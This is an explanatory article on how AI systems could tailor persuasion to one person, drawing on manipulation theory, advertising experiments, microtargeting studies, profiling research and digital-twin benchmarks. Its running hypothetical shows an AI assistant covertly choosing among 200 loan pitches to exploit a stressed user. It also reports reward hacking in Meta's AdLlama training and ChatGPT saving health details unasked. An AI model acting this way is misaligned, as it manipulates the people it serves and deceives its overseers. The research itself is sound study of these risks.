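# How an AI system trained on many people's responses could tailor influence to one person

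## What tailored influence is and why it causes concern

Tailoring means choosing or writing a message to fit what the sender knows about the recipient. Salespeople and preachers have always done it. Advertisers call it personalisation, and political campaigns call it microtargeting. Tailoring became a public worry after 2016, when the data firm Cambridge Analytica was accused of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their weak spots. An AI system trained on many people's reactions could add a new step by testing its arguments on a model of the person before the person hears any of them.

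A hypothetical company runs an AI assistant and holds records of millions of conversations. A lender pays the company for every loan its users take out. One user, a woman whose car has just broken down, asks the assistant for help with her monthly budget. The assistant generates two hundred ways of bringing up the loan. Some lead with the monthly payment, others with the speed of approval or the repair bill. A model that the company has fitted to her past conversations estimates how likely she is to accept the loan after reading each version. The assistant then shows her the version that scored best, and every sentence in it may be true.

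She never sees the other 199. A human salesman can't hide his failures this way, because he has to try his opening on the customer herself. Even if it fails, she has heard it and learned something about what he wants. People probably notice that someone is trying to influence them largely because of clumsy attempts like this.

The woman here is the target, the one person whose belief or behaviour the system is there to change. The company is the operator, which decides what the system tries to achieve. The process has four steps:

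1. Learn from many people. The operator trains a response model, which predicts how people will receive a message, on the recorded reactions of its users.
2. Model one person. The operator adds what it holds on the target, so that the predictions become predictions about her. One way to do this is a digital twin, a language model that receives one person's data and an instruction to answer as she would.
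3. Run simulated trials. The system tests candidate messages on the model instead of on her, and ranks them.
4. Deliver and learn again. The target gets the winner, and her reply (or her silence) goes into the records for the next round.

Any of these steps can fail. If the model of her is bad, choosing the phrasing it rates highest out of two hundred mostly selects for the model's errors. Nobody at the company has to read the messages or know why one was rated highest, which matters a good deal for what to call the process.

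### Persuasion or manipulation?

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does by giving them reasons they can examine and reject. Manipulation prevents them from weighing the influence by concealing it, deceiving them or exploiting a weakness.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses the words differently. It counts manipulation as one kind of persuasion and calls the open kind "rational persuasion". The difference is only in wording, but it affects how to read experiments, because a study that measures how far opinions moved usually can't show which kind of influence moved them. Akbulut and colleagues named their own measure "persuasive efficacy" because it may pick up both rational persuasion and manipulation.

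In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an account of manipulation that later writers keep arguing with. They define it as intentionally and covertly steering another person's decision by finding and exploiting a weak point in how she decides. The influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Manipulation therefore differs from coercion, which is open. A mugger, for example, wants his victim to know about the knife. Lying is only one form of manipulation, since a manipulator can also use temptation, guilt or a mental shortcut without saying anything false. Manipulation does harm even when things turn out well. Someone who secretly steers a friend into eating better takes that decision away from him, even though his health improves.

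Their own examples resemble the loan. They consider a doctor's contact details on a health website ordinary advertising, but they consider a psychiatrist's advertisement manipulation when it reaches people with suspected depression at the hours when those people probably feel worst. They also mention high-interest loans aimed at the financially desperate as an easy next step.

The assistant's message meets one of the account's conditions, because the search that produced it is hidden. The woman can't discover the other candidates or their scores by rereading the message. The account also requires that the influence exploit a weakness, and whether this message does so depends on why it scored highest. It may have been the clearest explanation of the interest rate, in which case she got a good reason from a hidden search. Or it may have scored highest because it mentioned the car late in the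 evening, when she is tired, frightened of losing her job and likely to skip the terms. The score can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it is only the probability that she will accept.

Then there is intention. The company told the system to raise the number of accepted loans. Nobody told it to look for frightened people.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* with cases in mind where a system manipulates people without its designers meaning it to. They set out four criteria that a definition of manipulation might use (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and explain what is hard about each, but they offer no single definition.

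Training gives a system an incentive to influence people if influencing them raises its reward. A system that the company rewards when people accept loans has this incentive, but that doesn't show that it manipulated anyone.

A system intends a behaviour, as they use the word, if one can understand it as planning how that behaviour will affect some objective. This does not imply that the machine has a mind. One formal version they cite counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and rated it at least as good as any of them by its own model of the world. This is usually very hard to check, because a language model's model of the world is hard to read from its weights. It is easy in the loan case, because the system had two hundred alternatives, an explicit prediction for each, and a rule to take the highest. So the system intended her acceptance in the technical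 sense, though no person may have intended to exploit her in the ordinary sense.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether this means not knowing how the system decides, how its makers trained it, or that there is a system at all. The borrower knows that she is talking to an AI but doesn't know about the two hundred phrasings, so the company's lawyer could call the influence open and a critic could call it covert, both consistently with the definition. A notice that "messages may be personalised" wouldn't be enough to make the influence open, at least for Susser and colleagues, who think a person needs to understand who is influencing her, by what strategy and why.

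The accounts differ most on harm. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Suppose the loan pays for the repair and the repair saves her job. Then there is no harm, and if manipulation requires harm, there is no manipulation either. Susser and colleagues would say that her decision-making was still impaired. Now suppose she would otherwise have borrowed from a credit union at half the rate. The loan then looks clearly harmful, but only because someone chose the credit union as the point of comparison. Akbulut and colleagues deal with the problem by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to get round a person's reasoning, while outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and leaves her worse off.

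Another difficulty for the hidden-influence account is that most people consider guilt trips and nagging manipulative, yet both are easy to notice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, would therefore drop hiddenness as a requirement. On his view, a manipulator chooses a means of influence without caring whether it shows the target any reasons she has to go along. He called this "careless" influence. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* later renamed the account the indifference view, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators are meticulous.

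On the indifference view, the loan assistant manipulates even in the benign version of the case, where the clear explanation of the interest rate scores highest. The assistant would have sent whichever message scored highest, so it was only luck that it sent a clear one. It would still be manipulation if the company published the whole procedure. A lot of ordinary selling is also manipulation on this view. Klenk accepts this, and holds that calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

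The definition at the start of this discussion (hiding, deceiving or exploiting a weakness) works well enough for judging a loan assistant, though philosophers complain that such lists never show what their items have in common. It suggests a rough test, which is whether the message would still work on the borrower if she could see the other 199 and their scores. A clear account of the interest rate probably would, but the late-evening mention of the car probably wouldn't. Researchers who build tests for manipulation have also had to choose a definition. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation by language models over several turns of conversation, cites Carroll and colleagues for a definition based on strategic, covert influence that gets round rational deliberation. That definition includes intent and covertness but doesn't mention harm.

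### Where the worry came from

Writers on AI safety worried about tailored influence before there was much to measure. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, is labelled "speculation" at the top. The essay argues that many ways of persuading people work only in one particular version, on one particular kind of person, and that a human persuader never gets enough attempts to find that version. A machine might, since it would have "access to millions of conversations with similar targets". Kokotajlo imagines a tool that flusters people with a hard question, kindly changes the subject, and returns a week later, when half of them go along with a conclusion that only a tenth would otherwise have accepted. He invented the figures to show the sort of regularity such a tool could find. He adds that past propagandists learned from slow and noisy signals,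 if they learned at all, whereas these tools could learn constantly from the entire population.

In the essay, Kokotajlo describes an input so well fitted to its target that the target agrees to a request or even changes sides. He thought this presumably wouldn't work on humans but might work on AIs, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it. That difference may now be smaller, because a digital twin is an attempt to copy a person, or enough of one to be useful.

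He expected gradual progress, improving defences and a modest decline in how well societies reason together, rather than a catastrophe. But he gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman and argued that the main limit on persuasion is time with the person. Canvassers and advertisements get only a few minutes and barely change people's views, while friends and spouses probably change them much more. An AI that people talked to every day could therefore influence them without superhuman arguments. Barnes described an assistant so dependable on everyday matters that users start to trust it on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news. Training data would also be cheap, since $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy 30 million ten-minute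 conversations with people who then report their opinions. She gave a 30 per cent chance that such an assistant would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range planning, but called her estimates "very made-up numbers".

Her reasons for doubt have held up as questions. Humans evolved among other humans who were trying to manipulate them, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left. And asking for someone's opinion straight after a conversation gives a poor training signal, because people don't always believe what they say and the change may not last. (The doubt about signals bites less on the loan company, which gets to count signatures.)

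*We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, a 2023 post by the user trevor on the forum LessWrong, argues that social media companies can already predict a person's traits and behaviour by comparing her with other people, and can then find what moves her with multi-armed bandit algorithms, which spread trials over several options and shift towards whichever works best. The post warns that such an algorithm "will keep trying until it finds something that works". This is an important difference from the loan case, because the algorithm experiments on live people, who are affected by its failures. The post also asserts, without giving data, that these systems become ten times more effective every four years. One commenter replied that none of this machinery was necessary, because the old techniques of demagogues, combined with individual attention at scale,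 would be enough.

All three pieces are conjectures that predate most of the experiments on AI persuasion. Experiments on personalisation have since produced conflicting results, as Akbulut and colleagues note.

### Quantity and ownership

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, would be worried about AI persuasion even if no phrasing worked much better than any other. McKenna reads the research as showing that AI is roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts, and thinks some of the alarm is overblown. But very few companies can build these systems, and those companies can produce arguments in any volume. McKenna's concern is that a small number of powerful actors may come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock that people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions.

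In the loan case, this moves attention away from the two hundred phrasings. Without a model of any individual user, one company can bring up borrowing on the same evening with every user who is short of money, and leave out the credit union every time.

The premise that AI systems are about as persuasive as humans now looks dated. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which AI models could out-persuade political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) predicts that, within our lifetimes, AI systems will become far more persuasive than any human and may not be reliably truthful. McKenna's concern about ownership applies however persuasive these systems become, but whether their skill is a separate concern depends on how far even the most skilled persuader could sway people. Barnes's evolutionary argument suggests that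 this limit is fairly low. But people need cues to become wary, and simulated trials remove some of them because the target never hears the clumsy attempts.

A message has a general effect, which is the same for everyone, and an individual effect, which differs from person to person. Tailoring can exploit only the individual effect. If the two hundred phrasings would have ranked in the same order for every user, the model of this one woman added nothing, because the company could have sent everyone the top-ranked one. Its advantage would then lie in its records and its reach, as McKenna fears. If the order changes a great deal from one borrower to the next, Kokotajlo's essay is the better guide.

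## Learning what moves people from many people's responses

A company has to start with records to find out whether the same one of its two hundred phrasings works best for every borrower. Each record contains a message someone saw, what the company knew about that person at the time, and what the person did next.

The part about the person can be very detailed. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes the "user embedding", a list of 72 numbers for each user that Meta uses to rank ads. The list condenses information such as the pages a user has liked and the number of ads she has clicked on, and it captures nearly everything Meta knows about her that is relevant to ad targeting. People can't interpret the individual numbers, but users with similar lists tend to react to ads in similar ways, so Meta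 can estimate her reaction to an ad she has never seen.

The part about what she did is thin by comparison, often just a click or the lack of one. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, found that a click gives little information about wording. They had a language model write new titles for a million items on an Alibaba shopping platform. For two weeks, users were equally likely to see any of an item's titles, including the human-written one. Chen and colleagues then trained models to pick the better of two titles. Models trained on items with at most 100 views were right 52.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, and those trained on items with more than 500 views were right 57.6 per cent of the time. The first title-writing model trained on this feedback beat the human-written titles in only 42.1 per cent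 of comparisons. A later version, which gave more weight to large and repeatable differences, got 1.11 per cent more clicks than the human-written titles. Learning about wording from clicks evidently takes more of them than most organisations have.

### Why random assignment matters

Suppose the loan assistant mentions the repair bill mainly to people who already seem likely to borrow. Those people accept more loans, so the repair-bill phrasing looks very effective even if it changed nobody's mind. More data won't fix this, because every new record contains the same bias. Randomly assigning the phrasing removes the bias because the groups then differ only by luck, and any difference in their behavior beyond that comes from the phrasing.

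The error isn't trivial in practice. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (2026) cites large field experiments in which estimates from ordinary advertising records differed substantially from those from randomised trials.

Even a test that looks randomised can be flawed. Burtch and colleagues compared two kinds of test that Meta sells to advertisers. A Lift test randomly assigns some users to a control group that can't see the ad. When the ad would have been shown to one of these users, Meta's system removes it at the last moment and shows the runner-up. An A/B test randomly divides users between two ads, but Meta's delivery algorithm still decides who in each half sees the ad, and it favours the people most likely to respond to that ad. The two ads can therefore reach quite different audiences.

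Burtch and colleagues checked how often this happens by comparing the audiences on the user embedding and on simpler traits such as age. In 3,204 Lift tests, 0.16 per cent of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a difference that matters. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22 per cent did. Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta at least part-time, say the differences in A/B tests are intentional, since an advertiser wants to know how an ad will do once the algorithm has found its audience. That is reasonable for an advertiser, but anyone who trains a response model on such data will partly mistake the effect of the algorithm's choice of audience for the effect of the words.

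### Predicting who will act and whom a message will change

To persuade people effectively, an operator needs to predict how much difference a message makes to each person, which marketers call uplift. A model can be excellent at predicting who will take out a loan and still be useless for this, because some people with a broken car will borrow, and others won't, regardless of what the assistant says. *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases* (2026) notes that uplift models typically learn from randomised trials, and that researchers have paid little attention to what happens when the data is biased. The advertising company Criteo has published data from large randomised ad trials for building such models.

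Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, set out the problem formally. Let Y(1) be what a person would do if she got the message and Y(0) what she would do if she didn't, with 1 for acting and 0 for not acting. The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can ever observe it, because she either gets the message or she doesn't. With random assignment, though, one can compare similar people:

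τ(x) = (average outcome of people with traits x who got the message) − (average outcome of people with traits x who did not)

So the "individual" effect in any such model is the average effect on people who resemble the individual in their recorded traits.

In their experiment, the City University of New York sent randomly chosen community college students text and email reminders to renew their applications for financial aid. In the 2017 trial, which included about 25,000 students, the reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37 to 43 per cent. A second trial in 2018 raised it from 38 to 50 per cent. Athey and colleagues then asked whom the university should have reminded if it could only remind half. Starting with students in the middle, who were neither the most nor the least likely to file, worked best, and reminding those most likely to file also did well. Reminding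 those least likely to file did very badly, although organisations often target such people because they seem to need help most. Athey and colleagues estimated that, in one of the two years, their preferred way of choosing half the students would have kept about 75 per cent of the benefit of reminding everyone.

To see why, suppose a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by 1.5. A student with a 50 per cent chance of filing rises to 60 per cent, but one with a 5 per cent chance rises only to about 7 per cent. In the experiment, a simple model based on this kind of assumption beat a much more flexible machine-learning method, because the differences between students were too small for the flexible method to estimate well. Athey and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Eva Ascarza of programmes to keep customers from leaving. In that study, targeting the customers with the highest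 predicted risk of leaving worked considerably worse than targeting those on whom the programme had the largest estimated effect.

The loan assistant described earlier predicts only how likely the woman is to accept after each phrasing. That is enough for choosing between phrasings, provided the company once assigned them at random. Her chance of borrowing without any message is the same whichever phrasing she reads, so the phrasing with the highest predicted acceptance also has the highest uplift. Ignoring that chance would be a mistake when the company decides which users to approach at all.

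### General and individual effects

The effect of a message m on a person i has three parts:

effect of m on i = a(m) + b(i, m) + noise

Here a(m) is the general effect, the average over everyone in the population. The individual effect, b(i, m), is the part of this person's difference from that average that a good enough model could predict. For any one message, the individual effects average to zero across the population. Noise is everything else that moved her that day.

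An operator who tests messages on the whole population and sends everyone the winner already gets the largest a(m). Tailoring can improve on this only through the part of b that differs from one message to another for the same person. Someone who is easily swayed by any message has a high b for every message, which helps the operator decide whom to contact but not what to tell her.

Take a population of two equally large groups and three messages, with effects in points of opinion change:

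| Message | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | General effect a | Individual effects b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +4 | 4.0 | 0 and 0 |
| B | +6 | +1 | 3.5 | +2.5 and −2.5 |
| C | +1 | +5 | 3.0 | −2 and +2 |

The best single message is A, which moves people 4.0 points on average. If the operator puts everyone in the right group, sending B to the first group and C to the second moves people (6 + 5) / 2 = 5.5 points on average. Tailoring then adds 1.5 points, or 37.5 per cent, to the effect of the best single message.

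Perfect tailoring uses only the two messages with the worst averages, never A. A campaign that tested all three on the general public and kept only A would have discarded both messages that tailoring could use.

The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on what it is compared with. A message picked at random from the three moves people 3.5 points on average, and perfect tailoring adds 2 points to that. But half a point of this gain comes from avoiding the weaker messages, which requires no personal data. Experiments that compare a tailored message with a random one therefore overstate what tailoring adds.

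The individual effect is also much harder to measure than the average effect. It takes four times as many people to measure the difference between a message's effects on two halves of a sample as precisely as its average effect on the whole sample. If that difference is half the size of the average effect, detecting it just as reliably takes sixteen times as many people. The number of people needed grows quickly when there are dozens of traits and hundreds of messages.

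Many websites use contextual bandits, which learn as they go instead of from a separate trial. They work like the bandit algorithms mentioned earlier but also take account of who the user is. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes such an algorithm, which observes a user's features and the available options, chooses an option, records whether the user clicked, and updates its estimates. It gets no feedback on the options it didn't choose, so it must sometimes try options other than the current favourite to find out whether they are better. To choose, it estimates each article's click rate for this user, adds a margin that is larger when the estimate is less certain, and shows the article with the highest total. In a test on records of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, it got 12.5 per cent more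 clicks than a bandit that ignored who the user was. Since a bandit that ignores the user can only learn a(m), the 12.5 per cent is a direct estimate of how much b added on a news page. People's tastes in news probably differ more than their reactions to an argument do, so the figure may overstate the gain from tailoring persuasion.

### Training a language model on clicks

A bandit chooses from messages that somebody has already written, while Meta's language model AdLlama writes new ones. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained it to suggest new versions of an advertiser's text that people would click on.

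The training data came from before the AI tool existed. Advertisers on Facebook had long tested several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same image, title and targeting criteria. Jiang and colleagues took texts that had been shown at least 2,000 times and formed about 7 million pairs. In each pair, the winner was the text with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. They used clicks because purchases, which advertisers care about more, are too rare to give a steady signal.

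On these pairs they trained a reward model, a response model that gives each text a score r. The model turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the first text beats the second:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and training adjusts the scores so that the actual winners tend to score higher. On pairs not used in training, the reward model picked the winner about 57 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but it ranked similar texts less accurately.

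They then used the reward model to train a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model had already learned to imitate a curated set of ads. In the reinforcement learning stage it wrote new versions of an ad, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring texts more likely. The quantity it maximised was

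r(x, y) − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length of y)

where x is the advertiser's original text and y the new one. The drift term keeps the model from straying too far from normal ad writing, and the length term is there because the model otherwise tended to write texts that were too long.

PPO reliably raised the score, but after enough steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The language model had begun to exploit flaws in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues monitored the scores from a second reward model, trained on different data, and asked a few people to judge samples. They used these checks to choose a version from before the decline.

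From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. Click-through rates were 6.7 per cent higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3 per cent compared with 3.1 per cent (p = 0.0296). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more variations, but not more ads. A reward model that is wrong 43 per cent of the time was therefore accurate enough to change behaviour on a platform where advertisers had been optimising for years.

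Probably very little of this was tailoring, because AdLlama learned mainly the general effect. Its reward model takes in the text of an ad and nothing about the reader, and it learned from click-through rates averaged over thousands of views. A text that half the audience loves and the other half ignores gets a middling score. In the three-message example, this training would push the language model toward A and away from B and C.

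Some of the individual effect may have come from Meta's delivery system. The tool that tested the human-written texts also optimised which ones people saw, so the two texts in a training pair may have reached different audiences, as in the A/B tests that Burtch and colleagues examined. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the difference in clicks to the text. Advertisers who used more variations also gave the delivery system more texts to match with viewers, which could account for part of the 6.7 per cent.

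AdLlama had one round of training on old records and never learned from the results of its own ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest training the model on those results, which would let it discover styles that no human advertiser had tried. But training on user feedback can also produce manipulation that nobody asked for.

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system at the Chinese search company Baidu, whose reward is closer to what advertisers want. The reward combines a prediction of whether a viewer will click and then buy or sign up with rewards for quality and variety. The quality part penalises exaggerated or misleading claims. In live use, the system raised the rate of clicks that led to a purchase or sign-up by 9.19 per cent over Baidu's previous system. Its input includes the user's search query, which hints at what she wants at that moment, but it has no profile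 of her, so it treats two people who type the same words alike.

### Matching tested messages to new people

Measuring the individual effect in politics requires testing several messages on a sample, learning which kinds of people each one moves, and then assigning messages to new people. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues did this with ready-made video ads in 2022, before the recent experiments with AI persuaders. They published the results in *PNAS* in 2023 as *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*.

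According to MIT News (*Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*), more than 23,000 people took part in the first phase. Researchers randomly assigned each person either to watch one of many video ads about a policy or to receive only basic information about it. One ad campaign was about the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and the other was about universal basic income. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the responses. The second phase had more than 5,000 new participants. Some saw an ad the model had picked for them, some saw the single ad that had done best in the first phase, and some saw a random ad. A control group again received only the basic information.

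On average, the ads that the model picked were about 70 per cent more effective than the best single ad, which is the right baseline. That gain is well above the 37.5 per cent in the three-message example. But all of it came from using one personal characteristic, such as party affiliation. Using up to four characteristics, including age and moral values, added nothing.

The gain also depended heavily on the subject. On immigration, tailored ads were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A second experiment tested whether choosing different issues for different people could move their politics in a general direction. It found no gain over showing everyone one well-tested ad, though tailoring still beat picking untested ads at random.

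Earlier research was mixed on whether targeting makes messages more effective. Harukawa (2021) cites a large panel study of presidential campaign ads by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, which found small average effects that varied so little between people that targeting seemed to offer little benefit. Harukawa contrasts this with psychology research, which found that knowing something about the recipients could make messages more effective.

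Extra characteristics added nothing in Tappin and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because party affiliation accounts for most of the predictable differences in how Americans react to a political ad. If so, a far richer profile would add nothing either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) is consistent with this explanation, since it found that personalising an AI's arguments added only 0.43 percentage points on average. Alternatively, the experiment's 23,000 people, spread over many ads, may have been too few to detect finer differences. In that case, an operator with millions of recorded conversations could find individual effects that the experiment missed.

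Political campaigns have trouble collecting that much data. David Rand, one of the study's authors, told MIT News that a company selling widgets on Facebook learns whether each person bought one and can keep improving its targeting, whereas reliable information about voters' attitudes and choices is much harder to get. The loan company gets the same kind of feedback as the widget seller. An AI assistant that discusses politics with its users falls in between, because it can record their replies but not their votes.

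## Building a model of one person

A loan company that has recorded how thousands of people respond to its phrasings can predict something about a new user once it knows which of them she resembles. It already has data on how people respond to mentions of a repair bill, for example, so it doesn't have to learn that from her. A few clues may be enough to identify the people she resembles.

Suppose a population has two equally large groups that respond to different messages, and two thirds of group 1 write to the assistant late at night, but only one third of group 2 do. Guessing a user's group from this one habit is right 67 per cent of the time. With three clues of the same strength, going with the majority is right 74 per cent of the time, with five clues 79 per cent, and with eleven 88 per cent. The calculation assumes that the clues are independent within each group. Real clues overlap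 (people who write late at night probably also shop late at night), so each extra one adds less. The hard part is discovering which habits separate the groups, and how well. That takes data from many people, but the company only has to do it once.

Recommender systems usually have no neat groups. Many of them describe each person i by a short list of numbers u and each message m by a list v of the same length k, and predict her reaction by multiplying them in pairs and adding up:

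reaction of i to m = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

The company can use other people's reactions to estimate the numbers for every message. For a new user, only k unknowns remain, so a handful of informative reactions can let the company estimate them roughly and predict her response to thousands of messages she has never seen. This method cannot capture anything about her that has no parallel in the records.

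### Facts, traces and conversations

The user states some clues herself, such as her age or the broken car. An operator with no records on her can now also gather a good deal from the open web. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that searches openly accessible websites and databases and compiles a dossier on a person. AI agents matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' family, relationships and location, at an eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers' median estimate was that a dossier represented 30 hours of human work. In one case the agent found a home address by noticing that a family email domain encoded the street and house number. In another it dated two relationships closely enough to reveal an affair.

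According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, each dossier cost about $100 to produce, and the 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Such a dossier is much more useful to a blackmailer than to a lender choosing between phrasings, but a person's job history and family circumstances would still help the lender find the earlier borrowers she resembles.

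Other clues are traces of behaviour, like the clicks and likes from which Meta derives a list of 72 numbers for each user. Language models can also draw on photos and calendars, which older advertising systems could hardly use. Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 465 people installed an app that passed data from their phones to a language model and asked it to speculate about sensitive characteristics. The model often made accurate and invasive inferences, including about the people around the phone's owner, though some of its inferences were wrong.

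A model may also be able to use conversation to infer things that the user never said. In a test for *IP-Dialog* (2025), a benchmark for personalised chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were better than human annotators at inferring users' attributes from 100 samples of past dialogue. But a program wrote the dialogues for imaginary users with known attributes, so the clues were probably easier to find than in a real person's conversation, especially if that person had something to hide.

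The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run a game in which a human or AI detective talks to a person and tries to infer a personal detail that the person is concealing. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) includes the results, which come from 5,060 conversations and 35 models. Human detectives were right 53 per cent of the time and the best frontier models about 57 per cent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right 74 per cent of the time after fine-tuning (extra training).

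The best frontier models are four points apart from people and 17 points behind the fine-tuned models. Specific training evidently mattered much more here than general ability. Testing public chatbots without further training could therefore underestimate the risk, since an operator with a large stock of recorded conversations is well placed to train its own model.

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's work, Gausen called AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secret information. She based this on social deduction games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to keep the information from any partner that was an AI. The word is fair if it means "better than people", but people aren't very good at extracting secrets. Unlike a player, the borrower has no reason to hide her car trouble from a budgeting assistant, and will probably tell it more in ten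 minutes than a player would reveal in an hour.

### What ChatGPT writes down

An assistant can carry what it learns about a user from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT's memory feature does this by saving short notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes. The study recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it. Sixty-five of them had notes in their files.

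ChatGPT made 96 per cent of the notes without being asked. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they will have missed some indirect requests, though hardly enough to change the overall result.

The notes most valuable to a persuader are probably the psychological ones, which record what the user wants, intends, feels, knows or believes, rather than names and job titles. These made up 52 per cent of all notes. One recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly over big career decisions. Of the psychological notes, 73 per cent contained a desire and only 14 per cent an emotion. Desires tend to outlast moods, so a note about one is still useful months later, both for helping the user and for selling to her.

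Personal data, as the GDPR defines it, appeared in 28 per cent of the notes. ChatGPT had stored health information on 35 per cent of the participants, although OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains the system not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. GPT-4o labelled the notes, and Dash and colleagues checked samples by hand. Their labels matched the model's 93 per cent of the time on psychological content but only 74 per cent of the time on personal data, so the 28 per cent figure is much less reliable than the 52 per cent figure for psychological content.

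Dash and colleagues report that 84 per cent of the notes are directly grounded in what users wrote. They counted how many of a note's words appear anywhere in the user's messages or earlier notes, which is an easy test to pass. In a stricter check, again with GPT-4o as the judge, 77 per cent of notes stated or paraphrased something the user had said, 14 per cent were logical inferences, and 9 per cent had weak support or none. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and the resulting note was that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably true, but the user might have been asking for someone else.

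Only about 9 per cent of the 22,971 messages in these conversations led to a note. Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, using examples from just five users, and found that notes on every message would have revealed more sensitive information. An operator that keeps the full conversations can make those notes later.

### Digital twins

The simplest way to build a digital twin is to put the person's data into a language model's prompt. The data may be a few demographic facts, an interview, hundreds of survey answers, or a summary of any of these. Each person's twin uses the same model with a different prompt.

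Fine-tuning trains the model further on recorded answers. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, mention a project that used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social-science experiments. That project mainly tested whether its model could reproduce the spread of answers in a group, which is a different task from predicting one member's answer. Fine-tuning can also give worse results than prompting alone, as in a case cited by Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *SYN-DIGITS*.

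Researchers score a twin by holding back some of the person's answers and asking the twin the same questions. The best-known result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the researchers put each transcript into the prompt for that person's twin. The twins then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and scored 85 per cent.

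People often quote this as if the twins got 85 answers in 100 right, but they got about 69 right. When the participants themselves took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only about 81 per cent of their own answers, and Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other:

0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

This adjustment is reasonable, because an answer that changes within two weeks is partly noise and no model could predict it reliably. But an operator that acted on the twins' answers would still get about three in ten wrong. On the same adjusted scale, twins given only demographic facts scored about 71 per cent. Twins given a random fifth of the interview scored about 79 per cent, so about half an hour's worth of talk provided most of the benefit.

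Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for testing digital twins, from 2,058 people who each answered more than 500 questions. Their twins got about 72 per cent of held-back answers right, while people repeated their own earlier answers about 82 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an adjusted score of 88 per cent, slightly better than Park and colleagues' result.

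Accuracy is a poor guide to whether twins would be useful for tailoring, because a model can be accurate just by predicting how people in general answer. If nine people in ten answer yes to a question, a model that says yes for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time but contains no information about any individual. Tailoring needs twins that differ from one another in the way that the people do. Correlation across people measures this. For a given question, it is high if the people whose twins give higher answers also give higher answers themselves. A model that gives everyone the average answer gets no credit.

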